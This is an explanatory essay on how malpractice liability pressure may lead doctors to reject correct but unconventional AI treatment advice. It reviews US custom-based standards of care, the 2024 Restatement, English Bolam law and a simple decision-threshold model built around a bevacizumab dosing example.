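# Liability pressure and the suppression of AI advice that departs from expert consensus

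## The question and the terms it needs

Medical malpractice law lets patients recover money from a doctor whose careless treatment injured them. American courts have traditionally decided what counts as careless by looking at what other doctors do. AI systems now read scans, suggest diagnoses and recommend drugs and doses, and some of their recommendations differ from what most doctors would choose. A doctor who follows such a recommendation and harms the patient may have to defend the choice in court. Legal scholars worry that doctors will reject such advice even when it is right, and that patients will lose some of the benefit AI could have given them. The same worry applies to anyone who must approve an AI system's advice and is personally responsible for the result, such as a trustee investing other people's money, but most of the research concerns American medicine.

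Few legal precedents exist on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology, according to experts cited in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026). Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI use as a possible factor, according to an opinion article by the ethicist Daniel Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning.

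### A recommendation to give five times the usual dose

The standard example comes from a 2019 article in the medical journal JAMA by W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen. In the version Dai and Singh (2021) give in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, the usual treatment for a patient with ovarian cancer is 15 milligrams of the drug bevacizumab per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, but the AI system recommends 75 milligrams per kilogram. The usual dose suits most patients, but a few do better on the higher one, and the doctor has to choose before anyone knows which group this patient is in.

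Suppose she does need the higher dose. If the doctor accepts the advice, she gets the better treatment and has nothing to sue over. If the doctor rejects it, she is harmed by getting too little of the drug, but the doctor is probably safe from liability because competent colleagues would have prescribed the same amount. Now suppose the AI system is wrong. If the doctor accepts the advice, the overdose injures her and the doctor will probably be liable. If the doctor rejects it, she gets the correct dose and has nothing to sue over.

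On this reading, the doctor faces legal danger in one of the four outcomes, which begins with accepting the advice. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion of Price and his co-authors that the "safest" legal use of medical AI is as "a confirmatory tool". A doctor who used it that way would treat the AI system's advice as support when it matched their own view and ignore it otherwise.

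Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, later put the case to 2,000 American adults, with doses of 900 and 4,500 milligrams. They told participants that the hospital routinely used the system, "Oncology-AI", and that it had all the relevant regulatory approvals. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, named the patient Ella and added doctors and laypeople from Germany to the sample. In both experiments the treatment harmed the patient in every version of the story, so participants judged only whether the doctor's choice was reasonable. The example is deliberately crude, with two doses, one of them right, and a doctor who can only accept or reject the recommendation.

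### Four kinds of advice

Advice is conventional if most qualified experts would do the same thing in the same case, and unconventional if they would not. Advice is right if it is the better choice for this patient. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four kinds of advice. The simple reading of the law that Price and his co-authors offered in 2019 applies to the ovarian cancer case as follows.

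| Advice | If the doctor accepts it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional and right (15 mg, and she needs 15) | Patient does well; no claim | Overdose; doctor probably liable |
| Conventional and wrong (15 mg, but she needs 75) | Patient underdosed; doctor probably safe | Patient does well; no claim |
| Unconventional and right (75 mg, and she needs 75) | Patient does well; no claim | Patient underdosed; doctor probably safe |
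| Unconventional and wrong (75 mg, but she needs 15) | Overdose; doctor probably liable | Patient does well; no claim |

The question concerns only AI advice that is unconventional and right, because only then can a doctor's caution about liability deprive the patient of better care. When conventional advice is right, the legally safest dose for the doctor is also the best one for the patient. When conventional advice is wrong, it does harm, but the doctor would most likely have made the same mistake without AI. When unconventional advice is wrong, the doctor's caution protects the patient, which is one of the purposes of malpractice law.

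Advice is unconventional when it departs from what most of the profession would say, so an AI system can contradict one doctor and still give conventional advice. In one of the simulated trials that Bettelheim describes, an AI system flagged a brain bleed on a scan where the radiologist had seen none. Mock jurors sided with the patient more often than when the AI system had agreed with the radiologist. If most competent radiologists would have spotted the bleed, the AI system's advice was conventional, and fear of a lawsuit gave the radiologist a reason to follow it.

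### Why a better system has to disagree, and why nobody can tell when it is right

An AI system that always gave the experts' answer would be right exactly as often as the experts, so any advantage it has over them must come from cases where the two differ. Price and his co-authors made this point in the 2019 article, and they expected more such cases if AI systems came to outperform even the best doctors.

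Suppose 100 patients each need one of two doses. Expert consensus picks the correct dose for 90 of them and the AI system for 94. The two agree on 90 patients and disagree on 10. Because there are only two doses, one side must be right in each disagreement. The AI system is right in seven and the experts in three. A doctor who rejects all ten unconventional recommendations treats 90 patients correctly, the same number as without AI. A doctor who accepts all ten treats 94 correctly, and one who could tell the seven from the three would treat 97 correctly.

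The JAMA opinion piece *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026) argued that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks, and that a human who steps in to correct it is likely to make the results worse. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". One of the five tasks is prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. A system can beat the average doctor at that by giving conventional advice more reliably, and a doctor runs little legal risk in following such advice. Outperforming the average doctor is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a system's unconventional advice is valuable, because that advice has to improve on the consensus itself.

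It is hard to tell the seven from the three, partly because many AI systems do not reveal how they reached a recommendation. Christopher Myers, a Johns Hopkins business professor, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that doctors often complain that such a system is sometimes right and sometimes wrong and "I don't know when or why". Myers and his co-authors write that doctors must avoid both relying on mistaken AI guidance and relying too little on accurate guidance. A doctor's training does not help much, because it largely consists of the consensus from which the advice departs. A fivefold dose looks like a mistake to a well-trained oncologist whether or not it is one. The outcome does not always settle the matter either. A patient who gets worse on the usual dose might have got worse on the higher one too, so a doctor can reject good advice for years without finding out.

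### Overseers, overrides and suppression

An *overseer* is the person who decides whether to act on an AI system's advice and is accountable for the result. In the example, this is the oncologist. Software companies sometimes write the role into their contracts. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

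An *override* is any rejection of AI advice by an overseer, for any reason and whether or not the advice was right. *Suppression* is an override of correct, unconventional advice that the overseer would have followed if not for fear of liability. An oncologist who turns down the 75-milligram dose because she distrusts the software has overridden the advice but not suppressed it, even if the dose was right, because she would have refused it without any fear of liability. Figures on how often clinicians reject correct AI advice therefore give, at best, an upper limit on how often suppression occurs.

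*Liability pressure* means the expected personal harm to the overseer from a lawsuit, in lost money, lost time, stress and damaged reputation. The doctor's estimate of that harm matters more than the actual harm. Doctors tend to overestimate their risk of being sued, and many believe a suit would damage them professionally, financially and emotionally, according to *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress.

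The *standard of care* is the conduct the law requires of a professional, and conduct below it is negligence. *Custom* is what members of a profession usually do, and malpractice law has often treated it as the standard of care.

Suppression is related to *defensive medicine*, which is care that a doctor chooses to lower legal risk. The Office of Technology Assessment called defensive medicine positive when a doctor adds tests, procedures or visits, and negative when a doctor avoids high-risk patients or procedures. Refusing the 75-milligram dose for fear of a lawsuit would be negative defensive medicine. An AI system can also prompt the positive form. A radiologist who sees nothing on a scan that the software flagged may order a second scan mainly for self-protection.

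The agency qualified its definition in two ways that apply equally to suppression. First, defensive care is not always bad for the patient, since many of the extra tests guard against a small chance of something serious. Second, the motive need not be conscious. A practice that began as legal caution can become so customary that doctors no longer know where it came from. An oncologist who refuses the higher dose may sincerely say that 15 milligrams is the usual dose. Asking doctors why they rejected advice will miss this kind of suppression.

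### How a malpractice claim works

To win, the patient must prove four things: the doctor owed her a *duty* of care, which the treatment relationship normally establishes; the doctor committed a *breach* of that duty by falling below the standard of care; the breach, and not the underlying disease, caused her injury (*causation*); and she suffered *damage*, a real harm for which a court can award money. In the United States each side hires its own experts, and at trial a jury usually decides which of them to believe. German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinions are often decisive, as Tacconelli and colleagues explain. Doctors carry insurance that typically pays for their defence and for any award up to the policy limit. Price and his co-authors advised them in 2019 to check how their insurers treat the use of AI. Only a fraction of claims reach a jury, and many more are settled.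 The parties negotiate settlements with a likely verdict in mind, so Tobia and colleagues consider jurors' opinions relevant to those claims too. Doctors win about eight in ten of the American cases that go to trial, but even then, and even with insurance, they have spent a great deal of time on the defence.

These requirements make one of the oncologist's two possible errors easier to sue over than the other. If she gave a mistaken dose of 75 milligrams, the patient's lawyer can easily find experts to testify that they would have given 15. If she refused a correct recommendation of 75, the lawyer must argue that the dose nearly every oncologist uses was careless in this case, and prove that a dose the profession does not yet accept would have spared the patient harm. The second claim could still succeed. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician who rejects a correct recommendation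 may be liable for disregarding available information. The AI system's output may also be in the patient's file.

### Three conditions

Suppression matters only if the law penalises departures from usual practice, and does so more heavily than it penalises the refusal of good advice. Price and his co-authors think American law does. In *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), Price, Gerke and Cohen argue that if doctors face liability for deviating from standard practice whatever an AI system recommends, they are likely to reject even correct recommendations that seem counterintuitive. Tobia and colleagues dispute the premise. They argue from their experiment that malpractice law may be a smaller barrier to AI advice than lawyers assume, and may even encourage doctors to take it.

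For liability to suppress advice, overseers must also respond to the penalty. Doctors will not change a prescription because of a legal risk they have never heard of or that their insurance fully covers, but an exaggerated fear of liability can change many prescriptions. Doctors may also respond before there is any advice to reject. In a theoretical model by Dai and Singh, a doctor worried about liability sometimes declines to consult the AI system at all, including in uncertain cases where it would have helped. The patient then loses the benefit of the advice, but the records contain no override.

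Finally, the rejected advice must have been worth following. A single recommendation can be right by luck, and the overseer cannot tell good disagreements from bad ones at the time, so the disagreements have to be judged as a group. In the invented example, the AI system was right in seven disagreements out of ten. If it were right in only three, a doctor who refused every unconventional recommendation for fear of a lawsuit would harm three patients and protect seven. The size of each error also matters, because one fatal overdose could outweigh several modest improvements, even for a system that is right more often than the experts.

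## How malpractice law treats a departure from usual practice

A doctor who refuses correct but unusual AI advice for fear of a lawsuit assumes that a court would condemn the unusual treatment and excuse the usual one. American law partly supports that assumption, because courts have long judged whether treatment was careful by what doctors usually do. That support has weakened since the 1970s and varies from state to state.

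### How a court decides

New Jersey judges tell jurors in malpractice trials to measure the doctor against the "knowledge and skill normally possessed and used by the average physician" and to learn that standard from expert witnesses, according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). A patient who sues there must also produce an expert's sworn statement that the care fell outside acceptable standards. A patient can proceed without an expert only in unusual cases, such as when any layperson could see the mistake or the doctor admits it.

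Under the traditional rule, expert witnesses describe customary practice, and the jury decides whether the doctor followed it. Pearson's *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases* (1976) called this the "well-nigh universal rule" in the United States. The rule can protect a customary treatment that nobody has shown to work. Peters's *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* quotes a decision upheld by Wisconsin's highest court in 2017, under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

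A doctor who departed from the majority's practice has a defence if a respectable minority of doctors would have done the same. Lawyers call this the "two schools of thought" doctrine. *Customary Standard of Care*, an article on how the law sets medical standards, describes the law's tolerance for such minorities as substantial. The defence gives little protection to the first oncologist to follow a software recommendation of 75 milligrams of bevacizumab per kilogram, because no group of doctors yet gives that dose.

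The patient has to prove the case, so a jury that cannot choose between the experts should find for the doctor. Juries appear to do this. Peters reviews studies that compared verdicts with the opinions of independent medical reviewers. Doctors won 70 to 80 per cent of the cases that the reviewers rated as toss-ups, and about half of those that the reviewers thought the patient should have won. These figures cover malpractice trials of every kind. A doctor who gave five times the usual dose can take only limited reassurance from them, because few reviewers would call that case a toss-up.

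Courts do not defer to custom in this way for most other trades. *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, concerned tugboats that lost their barges in a storm after going to sea without working radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so a tugboat owner could do what every other owner did and still be negligent. Courts have justified treating doctors differently mainly on the grounds that lay jurors are poorly equipped to condemn a practice that most doctors follow and that doctors can be trusted to put patients before profit. Peters doubts the second reason, noting that surgeons earn more by operating and that doctors who own a laboratory order far more tests from it.

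One American court did apply the tugboat rule to medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman lost sight to glaucoma that her ophthalmologist had not screened for. The profession did not routinely screen patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington State's highest court found the doctor negligent anyway. Few other courts followed, and lawyers now generally regard the case as an anomaly. If more had followed, a doctor could be liable for refusing good AI advice even when every colleague would have refused it too, and fear of a lawsuit would sometimes encourage doctors to follow such advice.

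### How many states still follow custom

Many states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, and treat custom only as evidence on that question. In a review published in 2000, Peters found that 12 jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had endorsed a reasonable-doctor standard, together about 40 per cent of jurisdictions. In 2023 Larry Stewart, a lawyer who represents patients, collected the model jury instructions from all fifty states. By his count, a majority used the reasonable-doctor standard or something close to it.

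Satz and Vertinsky were less optimistic in *Customary Corruption* (*William & Mary Law Review*, 2025). They hand-coded decided cases and statutes and found that custom is still critical to establishing doctors' liability in most states, and in many cases decisive. They worry most about prescribing, where drug companies can shape customary practice and so influence what counts as negligent.

The two findings are compatible because courts can apply a test differently from how it is worded. A judge may tell jurors to ask what a reasonable doctor would do, and the experts may then describe what doctors usually do. Conversely, Peters writes that in states that officially follow custom, trial judges often let an expert call the care unacceptable without referring to prevailing practice. Experts seldom know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and some patients are too unusual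 for any custom to exist. Peters considers a precise count of the states that follow custom virtually impossible. In most states, a doctor's lawyer would still have good reason to ask what other doctors do.

### What the 2024 restatement changed

In 2024 the members of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, law professors and practising lawyers, approved the medical malpractice part of its *Restatement of the Law Third*. It is the first restatement devoted to the subject. Restatements summarise judge-made law and sometimes advance it slightly. Courts often cite them but do not have to follow them.

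The new test, in Section 5, is whether similar providers would regard the doctor's care, skill and knowledge as competent in comparable circumstances. These include the patient's condition and personal characteristics, the state of medical knowledge, the treatments available at the time, and local resources. A patient can now argue that a common practice is obsolete and that competent doctors know it, and a doctor can argue that competent colleagues would accept an uncommon treatment. Peters thinks well-supported innovation is safer under this test than under custom.

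The profession still sets the standard. Hall, one of the three scholars who drafted the restatement, insists in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026) that jurors may not substitute their own view for what professionals regard as competent. An early draft of the restatement went further and treated custom as presumptively correct. Peters recounts that the drafters removed that language after fierce objections, mostly from patients' lawyers, but kept comments describing prevailing practices as "usually" competent.

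How much the new test helps a doctor who follows AI advice depends on whether competent colleagues have reason to accept it. If an AI system recommends a treatment that good trials support but few doctors have adopted, experts can testify that competent colleagues would accept it. But if the system recommends 75 milligrams on the basis of patterns that no oncologist has noticed, competent colleagues have no reason to approve of the dose, so the change from custom to competence hardly helps the doctor who gives it.

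Section 6 favours doctors who follow practice guidelines. A jury can find that care was acceptable from evidence that the doctor complied with an authoritative guideline, but it cannot find negligence because the doctor ignored one unless an expert supports that finding. Hall illustrates this with a doctor who tells a low-risk woman that she needs a mammogram only every two years, as a federal expert panel recommends. Twenty months after her last scan, she learns that she has advanced breast cancer. The doctor can get the case to a jury with the panel's guideline alone, but the patient cannot do so with only the American Cancer Society's advice to screen every year. Hall explains that several approaches are often reasonable, so failing to take one of them proves little. Stewart and another patients' lawyer, Robert Peck, call the difference unfair.

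The restatement also covers agreements between doctor and patient to take a nonstandard approach. According to The ALI Adviser, the US Supreme Court cited that section in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026 for the point that malpractice law sometimes lets patients consent to care that departs from the prevailing standard. The case was about free speech and a Colorado ban on conversion therapy for minors, so the Court did not decide how far such consent protects a doctor. An oncologist who explained the evidence for the higher dose and obtained the patient's agreement could at least argue that the consent was a defense.

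No reported decision had examined the restatement by March 2025, according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) warned doctors that many courts would continue for now to rely heavily on prevailing practice. Hall, who worked on the restatement, describes a restatement in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* as a synthesis of existing doctrine with very limited power to force the law to improve.

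### Why custom can penalise a better treatment

In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), the law professors Parchomovsky and Stein make the best-known argument that custom holds back medical progress. They argue that courts tax innovators and subsidise people who copy conventional methods. They imagine a doctor, Jane, who invents a way to stabilise the heads of patients with back injuries after car accidents. Her method causes permanent spinal damage in 2 per cent of patients, compared with 5 per cent for the customary method, which costs the same.

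For every 1,000 patients, Jane's method injures 20 and the customary method injures 50. Under a strict custom rule, Jane may have to compensate all 20, while doctors who use the customary method may owe nothing to their 50. A colleague who switches to Jane's method therefore prevents 30 injuries but takes on 20 potential claims. If doctors had to pay for every injury, the same switch would cut claims from 50 to 20. In practice, many injured patients never sue, which reduces the penalty for switching but does not create a reward for it.

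Rules of evidence can add to the penalty. Many state courts follow the *Frye* doctrine, under which judges exclude expert testimony outside the scientific consensus. An innovator may therefore struggle to get evidence for a new method before the jury. Parchomovsky and Stein expect some inventors to give up, some to leave finished inventions unused, and others to settle for small improvements on conventional methods, but they accept that large improvements will often reach the market anyway.

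A doctor who accepts unconventional AI advice is in much the same position as a colleague who adopts Jane's method. She may have to pay damages if the treatment fails, while her patients get the benefit of better treatment. Peters reports a similar complaint from university doctors, who told him it was safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited practices than to depart from them. Their accounts are anecdotal, but these doctors have unusually good access to new research.

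The example simplifies the problem by assuming everyone knows that the new method injures 2 per cent of patients and the old one 5 per cent. A doctor with those figures could persuade experts that the new method is competent care, and she might well win in a state with a reasonable-doctor standard. The respectable-minority defence would also protect later adopters once enough colleagues had switched. The liability burden is therefore heaviest for the first users in states that still treat custom as decisive. AI advice is often harder to defend than Jane's method because nobody may know how often the system's unconventional recommendations are right.

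Anna Laakmann wanted new protection for doctors who depart from custom after an informed discussion with the patient. In a *Jotwell* review of her article, Geistfeld (2015) argues that existing law may already contain part of the remedy. He notes that in ordinary negligence cases, a custom counts only if it fits the situation. A defendant who had to work under significantly different conditions from others in the trade had no custom to follow. Geistfeld would apply the same reasoning to medicine. A doctor could show that the custom did not apply because the patient differed from the usual case, and a patient could sue a doctor who followed the custom when the patient's condition called for something else.

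That reasoning suits much AI advice, which often picks out the few patients for whom the usual treatment is wrong. Suppose the system recommends 75 milligrams because of a mutation in the patient's tumour. The oncologist can name the mutation, and an expert can explain why the usual dose was designed for patients without it. If the system gives no reason, the oncologist can say only that the software classed this patient as different, and she has no independent way to show that it was right.

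Geistfeld's answer does not help Jane. Her method is better for accident victims in general, so she cannot argue that any one of them was an exception. A doctor would face the same difficulty if an AI system found that the whole profession was using too low a dose. Even where the argument works, the doctor makes it after the patient has been harmed and the lawsuit has begun. Geistfeld claims only that looking more closely at whether a custom fits the patient could "perhaps" reduce the disincentive.

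### How caution becomes law

Courts measure doctors against custom, but doctors also change custom by reacting to the law. Gibson's *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (2008) gives the example of a doctor who is nearly certain, after a physical examination and X-rays, that an infection caused a patient's swollen lymph node. She orders an ultrasound anyway, because a jury might blame her in the unlikely event of cancer. If enough colleagues do the same, the ultrasound becomes common practice, and a doctor who omits it falls below the standard of care. A doctor who wants a margin of safety must then add a biopsy, and the cycle can repeat.

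According to Gibson, this feedback requires that the law take its content from what people do, and that people consistently do more, or less, than the law requires. He expects doctors to do more than the law requires when they could face serious costs even after giving proper care and when extra caution is little burden to them. He also concedes that other forces must limit the process, because feedback alone would lead everyone to take absurd precautions, such as driving at two miles an hour.

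Gibson was writing about unnecessary tests, but the mechanism he described could also keep good AI advice out of medical practice. A doctor usually loses nothing by refusing an unconventional recommendation. If most doctors refuse, custom doesn't change, and the next doctor to receive the same recommendation faces the same legal risk. No respectable minority forms, because no doctor wants to go first. The system may be right for years without its advice becoming legally safer to follow. AI could also lead to extra tests. If radiologists order a second scan whenever software flags something they consider harmless, a court may eventually expect the second scan.

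Liability should discourage departures from usual practice less where courts ask what competent doctors would accept, because good evidence can then justify a departure before most doctors change their habits. The pressure could also reverse. Once most doctors follow an AI system's advice, following it is the usual practice, and a doctor who rejects the advice would have to defend that decision.

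### Where AI advice leaves the doctor exposed

The earlier table of bevacizumab doses, which follows the scheme of Price, Gerke and Cohen, has eight combinations of advice and response. The patient is harmed in four of them. For those four, the next table shows how each side might use the AI system's output at trial.

| AI advice and doctor's choice | Harm to the patient | Doctor's position under the custom rule | Likely use of the AI output as evidence |
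|---|---|---|---|
| System correctly advised 15 mg; doctor gave 75 | Overdose | Exposed | Patient: even the software recommended the usual dose |
| System wrongly advised 15 mg; doctor gave 15 | Too little drug | Protected | Doctor: the software agreed with the profession |
| System correctly advised 75 mg; doctor gave 15 | Too little drug | Protected | Patient: the doctor had a warning and ignored it |
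| System wrongly advised 75 mg; doctor gave 75 | Overdose | Exposed | Doctor: the departure had a reason |

The doctor is exposed to liability in both rows where she gave 75 milligrams and protected in both rows where she gave 15. Under the custom rule, the AI system's advice does not change that result, but it gives one side or the other more evidence to show the jury.

The value of the extra evidence depends mostly on the experts. A patient who received too little of the drug could show that the system had recommended more, but would still need an expert to testify that a competent oncologist would have followed the recommendation. Under the restatement, ignoring one guideline from a respected medical body does not by itself prove negligence, so ignoring one software recommendation is unlikely to prove it either. A doctor who gave the overdose could use the output to show that she had not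 chosen the dose arbitrarily. She too would need an expert to defend the dose, and a court that applies *Frye* might refuse to hear an expert whose opinion fell outside the consensus.

Price and his co-authors expect two of these results to change if doctors come to rely on AI. A doctor who follows a mistaken unconventional recommendation could gain protection once a respectable minority of colleagues routinely follows the system, and one who rejects a correct unconventional recommendation could lose protection once following the system is standard care. They think the new protection is likely to arrive well before the new liability, because the respectable-minority rule also protects doctors who keep to older methods. If they are right, doctors will for a time be legally safe whether they follow the system or ignore it. The pressure to suppress good advice is strongest before that period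 begins, and the feedback Gibson describes could delay its start.

### Declining to defer to a better machine in English law

English law protects doctors who follow a respectable minority practice. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered serious injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to take those precautions. The defendants were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that such an opinion must have a logical basis. A patient can therefore argue that a body of medical opinion is out of date, for instance because better technology exists.

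Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor is not automatically negligent for failing to defer to an AI system that is more accurate than the average doctor. The legal test is what a human doctor could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances, and a system's average accuracy does not determine this. A system may perform well overall but badly for patients like the one being treated. Berz cites research in which models used in hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A doctor often cannot tell how likely the system is to be wrong about a particular patient, or whether relying on it would improve on her own judgement.

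In Berz's view, a doctor has a duty to use or rely on AI only when an institution has endorsed the system, regulators have approved it, the doctor has enough information about it to make an informed judgement, and the patient has given valid consent. Berz accepts that a doctor could in principle be liable for not using a high-performing system that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. Michael Froomkin and his co-authors had gone further in 2019, predicting that malpractice law would require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines were demonstrably superior.

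One objection to Berz is that doctors routinely prescribe drugs based on average results, often without knowing exactly how the drugs work. Berz replies that drug regulators apply clear standards of safety and efficacy, and that the approval process for AI does not yet offer the same assurance. This reply will weaken as testing improves, but the point about individual patients will hold up longer. In the earlier example of ten disagreements, the AI system was right in seven. A doctor who sided with the experts all ten times would do worse than the system overall, yet she might be able to defend each decision as reasonable when she made it.

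On Berz's account, a doctor is therefore fairly safe in refusing unconventional advice from an opaque system, but following it is riskier unless a responsible body of doctors would support the choice. English law differs from the American custom rule mainly in how readily it accepts a minority's support. Written records matter whether the doctor follows the advice or refuses it. English courts expect a doctor who departs from established guidance to explain why, and Berz argues that they may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information it controlled about the AI system.

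### How little courts have decided

Almost all of this is prediction. Neel Guha and Michelle Mello, in Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 relevant decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of the 51 were unrelated to health care. The rest included claims about faulty care-management software, malfunctioning software in medical devices, and doctors who used software to make treatment decisions.

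A patient who sues a doctor over AI advice has to show that following or rejecting the advice was unreasonable. Guha and Mello expect this to be difficult because software is often opaque and may work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, which makes it hard to prove that the doctor should have foreseen the error. These difficulties also discourage lawsuits, so judges have fewer chances to clarify the law. Price and his co-authors built their table from general malpractice principles because they knew of no case that directly decided how an AI system's advice changes the standard of care.

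## How liability changes an overseer's decision to follow AI advice

A doctor who expects a court to condemn an unusual treatment may still prescribe it if she is confident enough that it is right. How confident she must be depends on how much she fears a lawsuit relative to how much she cares about the patient's result. A simplified model can quantify this comparison. It assumes that there are two treatments, that exactly one is right, that both mistakes harm the patient equally, and that the doctor can weigh the patient's health and her own legal risk on a single scale.

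### The confidence a doctor needs

The model has four quantities:

- *b* is the weight the doctor puts on the patient getting the right treatment.
- *q* is her belief, once she has seen the AI system's advice, that the unconventional treatment is right. It runs from 0 to 1.
- *L* is the liability pressure she faces if she chooses the unconventional treatment and it fails.
- *M* is the liability pressure she faces if she keeps to the usual treatment against the AI system's advice and it fails.

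L comes mainly from the law's reliance on custom, and M depends largely on how jurors treat a doctor who ignored the software. Both are averages that account for the chance that the patient never sues.

If the doctor chooses the unconventional treatment, she gains b with probability q and loses L with probability 1 − q, so her expected payoff is qb − (1 − q)L. If she keeps to the usual treatment, her expected payoff is (1 − q)b − qM. The unconventional treatment has the higher payoff only when

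q > (b + L) / (2b + L + M).

Without liability, the threshold is one half, and the doctor picks the treatment she thinks is more likely to be right. The threshold is also one half whenever L equals M, however large they are, because both mistakes are equally bad for her. It is above one half when L is larger than M, and below one half when M is larger. If L equals b and M is three times b, the threshold drops to one third, and the doctor will accept some advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

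The decision depends only on the relative sizes of the possible gains and losses. Doctors are therefore not necessarily more willing to follow AI advice that departs from consensus when a patient is seriously ill, because the damages a court might award can grow along with the benefit of the right treatment.

On the simplest reading of the custom rule, a doctor who gives the usual treatment is not liable, whatever the software advised, so M is zero. The threshold is then 2/3 if L equals b, and 4/5 if L is three times b. A doctor with the 4/5 threshold who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her patient needs the larger dose of bevacizumab will still give the usual one. If her estimate is accurate, then of every ten such patients, on average seven get too little of the drug and three avoid an overdose.

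Suppression happens only when q lies between one half and the threshold. Below one half, the doctor would have refused the advice even without fear of a lawsuit. The lower limit of one half is correct only if both mistakes are equally harmful. If a fivefold overdose is worse than an underdose, a careful doctor would want better than even odds before giving the larger dose, and refusing at 60 per cent could be good medicine.

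### How much of the benefit disappears

Suppose that q takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often and that the doctor's beliefs are accurate. Departing from the usual treatment improves the patient's expected result by (2q − 1)b, which is positive when q is above one half. Added up over all values of q from one half to 1, the possible benefit is b/4. A doctor with a threshold of t gives up the part between one half and t, which comes to b(t − ½)². With M at zero, the share of the benefit lost is

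(L / (2b + L))².

That is 11 per cent if L equals b and 36 per cent if L is three times b.

At a threshold of 2/3, the overseer refuses a third of the cases in which departing was the better bet, and at 4/5 she refuses 60 per cent. The benefit to patients falls by a much smaller share because the cases she refuses are those with the smallest expected benefit, so counting refusals would exaggerate the harm.

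These percentages also depend on q being evenly spread. A threshold of 4/5 would eliminate the whole benefit if every unconventional recommendation left the doctor between 50 and 80 per cent confident, and none of it if every one left her more than 80 per cent confident. A high threshold can also protect patients if the doctor trusts the software too much.

### How accurate the system has to be

The doctor's belief depends on both the system's accuracy and how often patients need the unconventional treatment. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 patients need the higher dose, and the system is equally accurate for patients who need it and patients who don't. By Bayes' rule, q is the share of the system's higher-dose recommendations that are correct.

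| System's accuracy | Correct recommendations of the higher dose | Mistaken ones | q | Doctor with L = b (threshold 0.67) | Doctor with L = 3b (threshold 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 95% | 95 | 45 | 0.68 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 99% | 99 | 9 | 0.92 | Accepts | Accepts |

A system that is right for 90 per cent of patients is wrong half the time when it recommends the higher dose, because patients who don't need that dose outnumber those who do by nine to one. Even a doctor with no concern about liability would have no reason to prefer its unconventional advice.

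At 95 per cent accuracy, liability leads the doctor with the higher threshold to reject all 140 recommendations of the larger dose. Of her 1,000 patients, 900 get the right treatment, the same number as without AI. If she had accepted the advice, 950 would have. At 99 per cent accuracy she accepts it, because the system is now accurate enough to outweigh the same legal penalty, and 990 patients get the right treatment.

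Accuracy has this effect only if the doctor knows about it and believes it. If she thinks a 99 per cent accurate system is only 90 per cent accurate, her q is one half, and she has no reason to follow its advice even without the threat of a lawsuit.

The penalty also has to stay fixed while accuracy improves, and the unconventional treatment has to be needed often enough. If only 10 patients in 1,000 need the higher dose, a 99 per cent accurate system recommends it correctly about ten times and mistakenly about ten times, so q is back at one half. Advice that applies to very few patients therefore requires an exceptionally accurate system, whatever the courts do.

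### When rejecting advice is costly too

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built a general model of a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss for any mistake made against an algorithm's recommendation. One of their examples is a judge who releases a defendant the algorithm recommended jailing and is blamed when the defendant commits a crime. Even without a lawsuit, an audit or public criticism could produce this extra loss. It could also be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and may measure both from the recommendation.

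In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the decision-maker follows the algorithm too often. For example, a judge may follow a recommendation to jail a defendant despite having learned something reassuring from the defendant's answers in court. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should recommend an option less often if people are afraid to reject it, and that it should sometimes give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it leaves the judge free to use what only the judge can see.

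Their basic model has no counterpart to L, the penalty for unconventional treatment. When a doctor already faces L, a penalty M for rejecting advice can correct her choice, because the threshold returns to one half when M equals L. This assumes she has already consulted the system.

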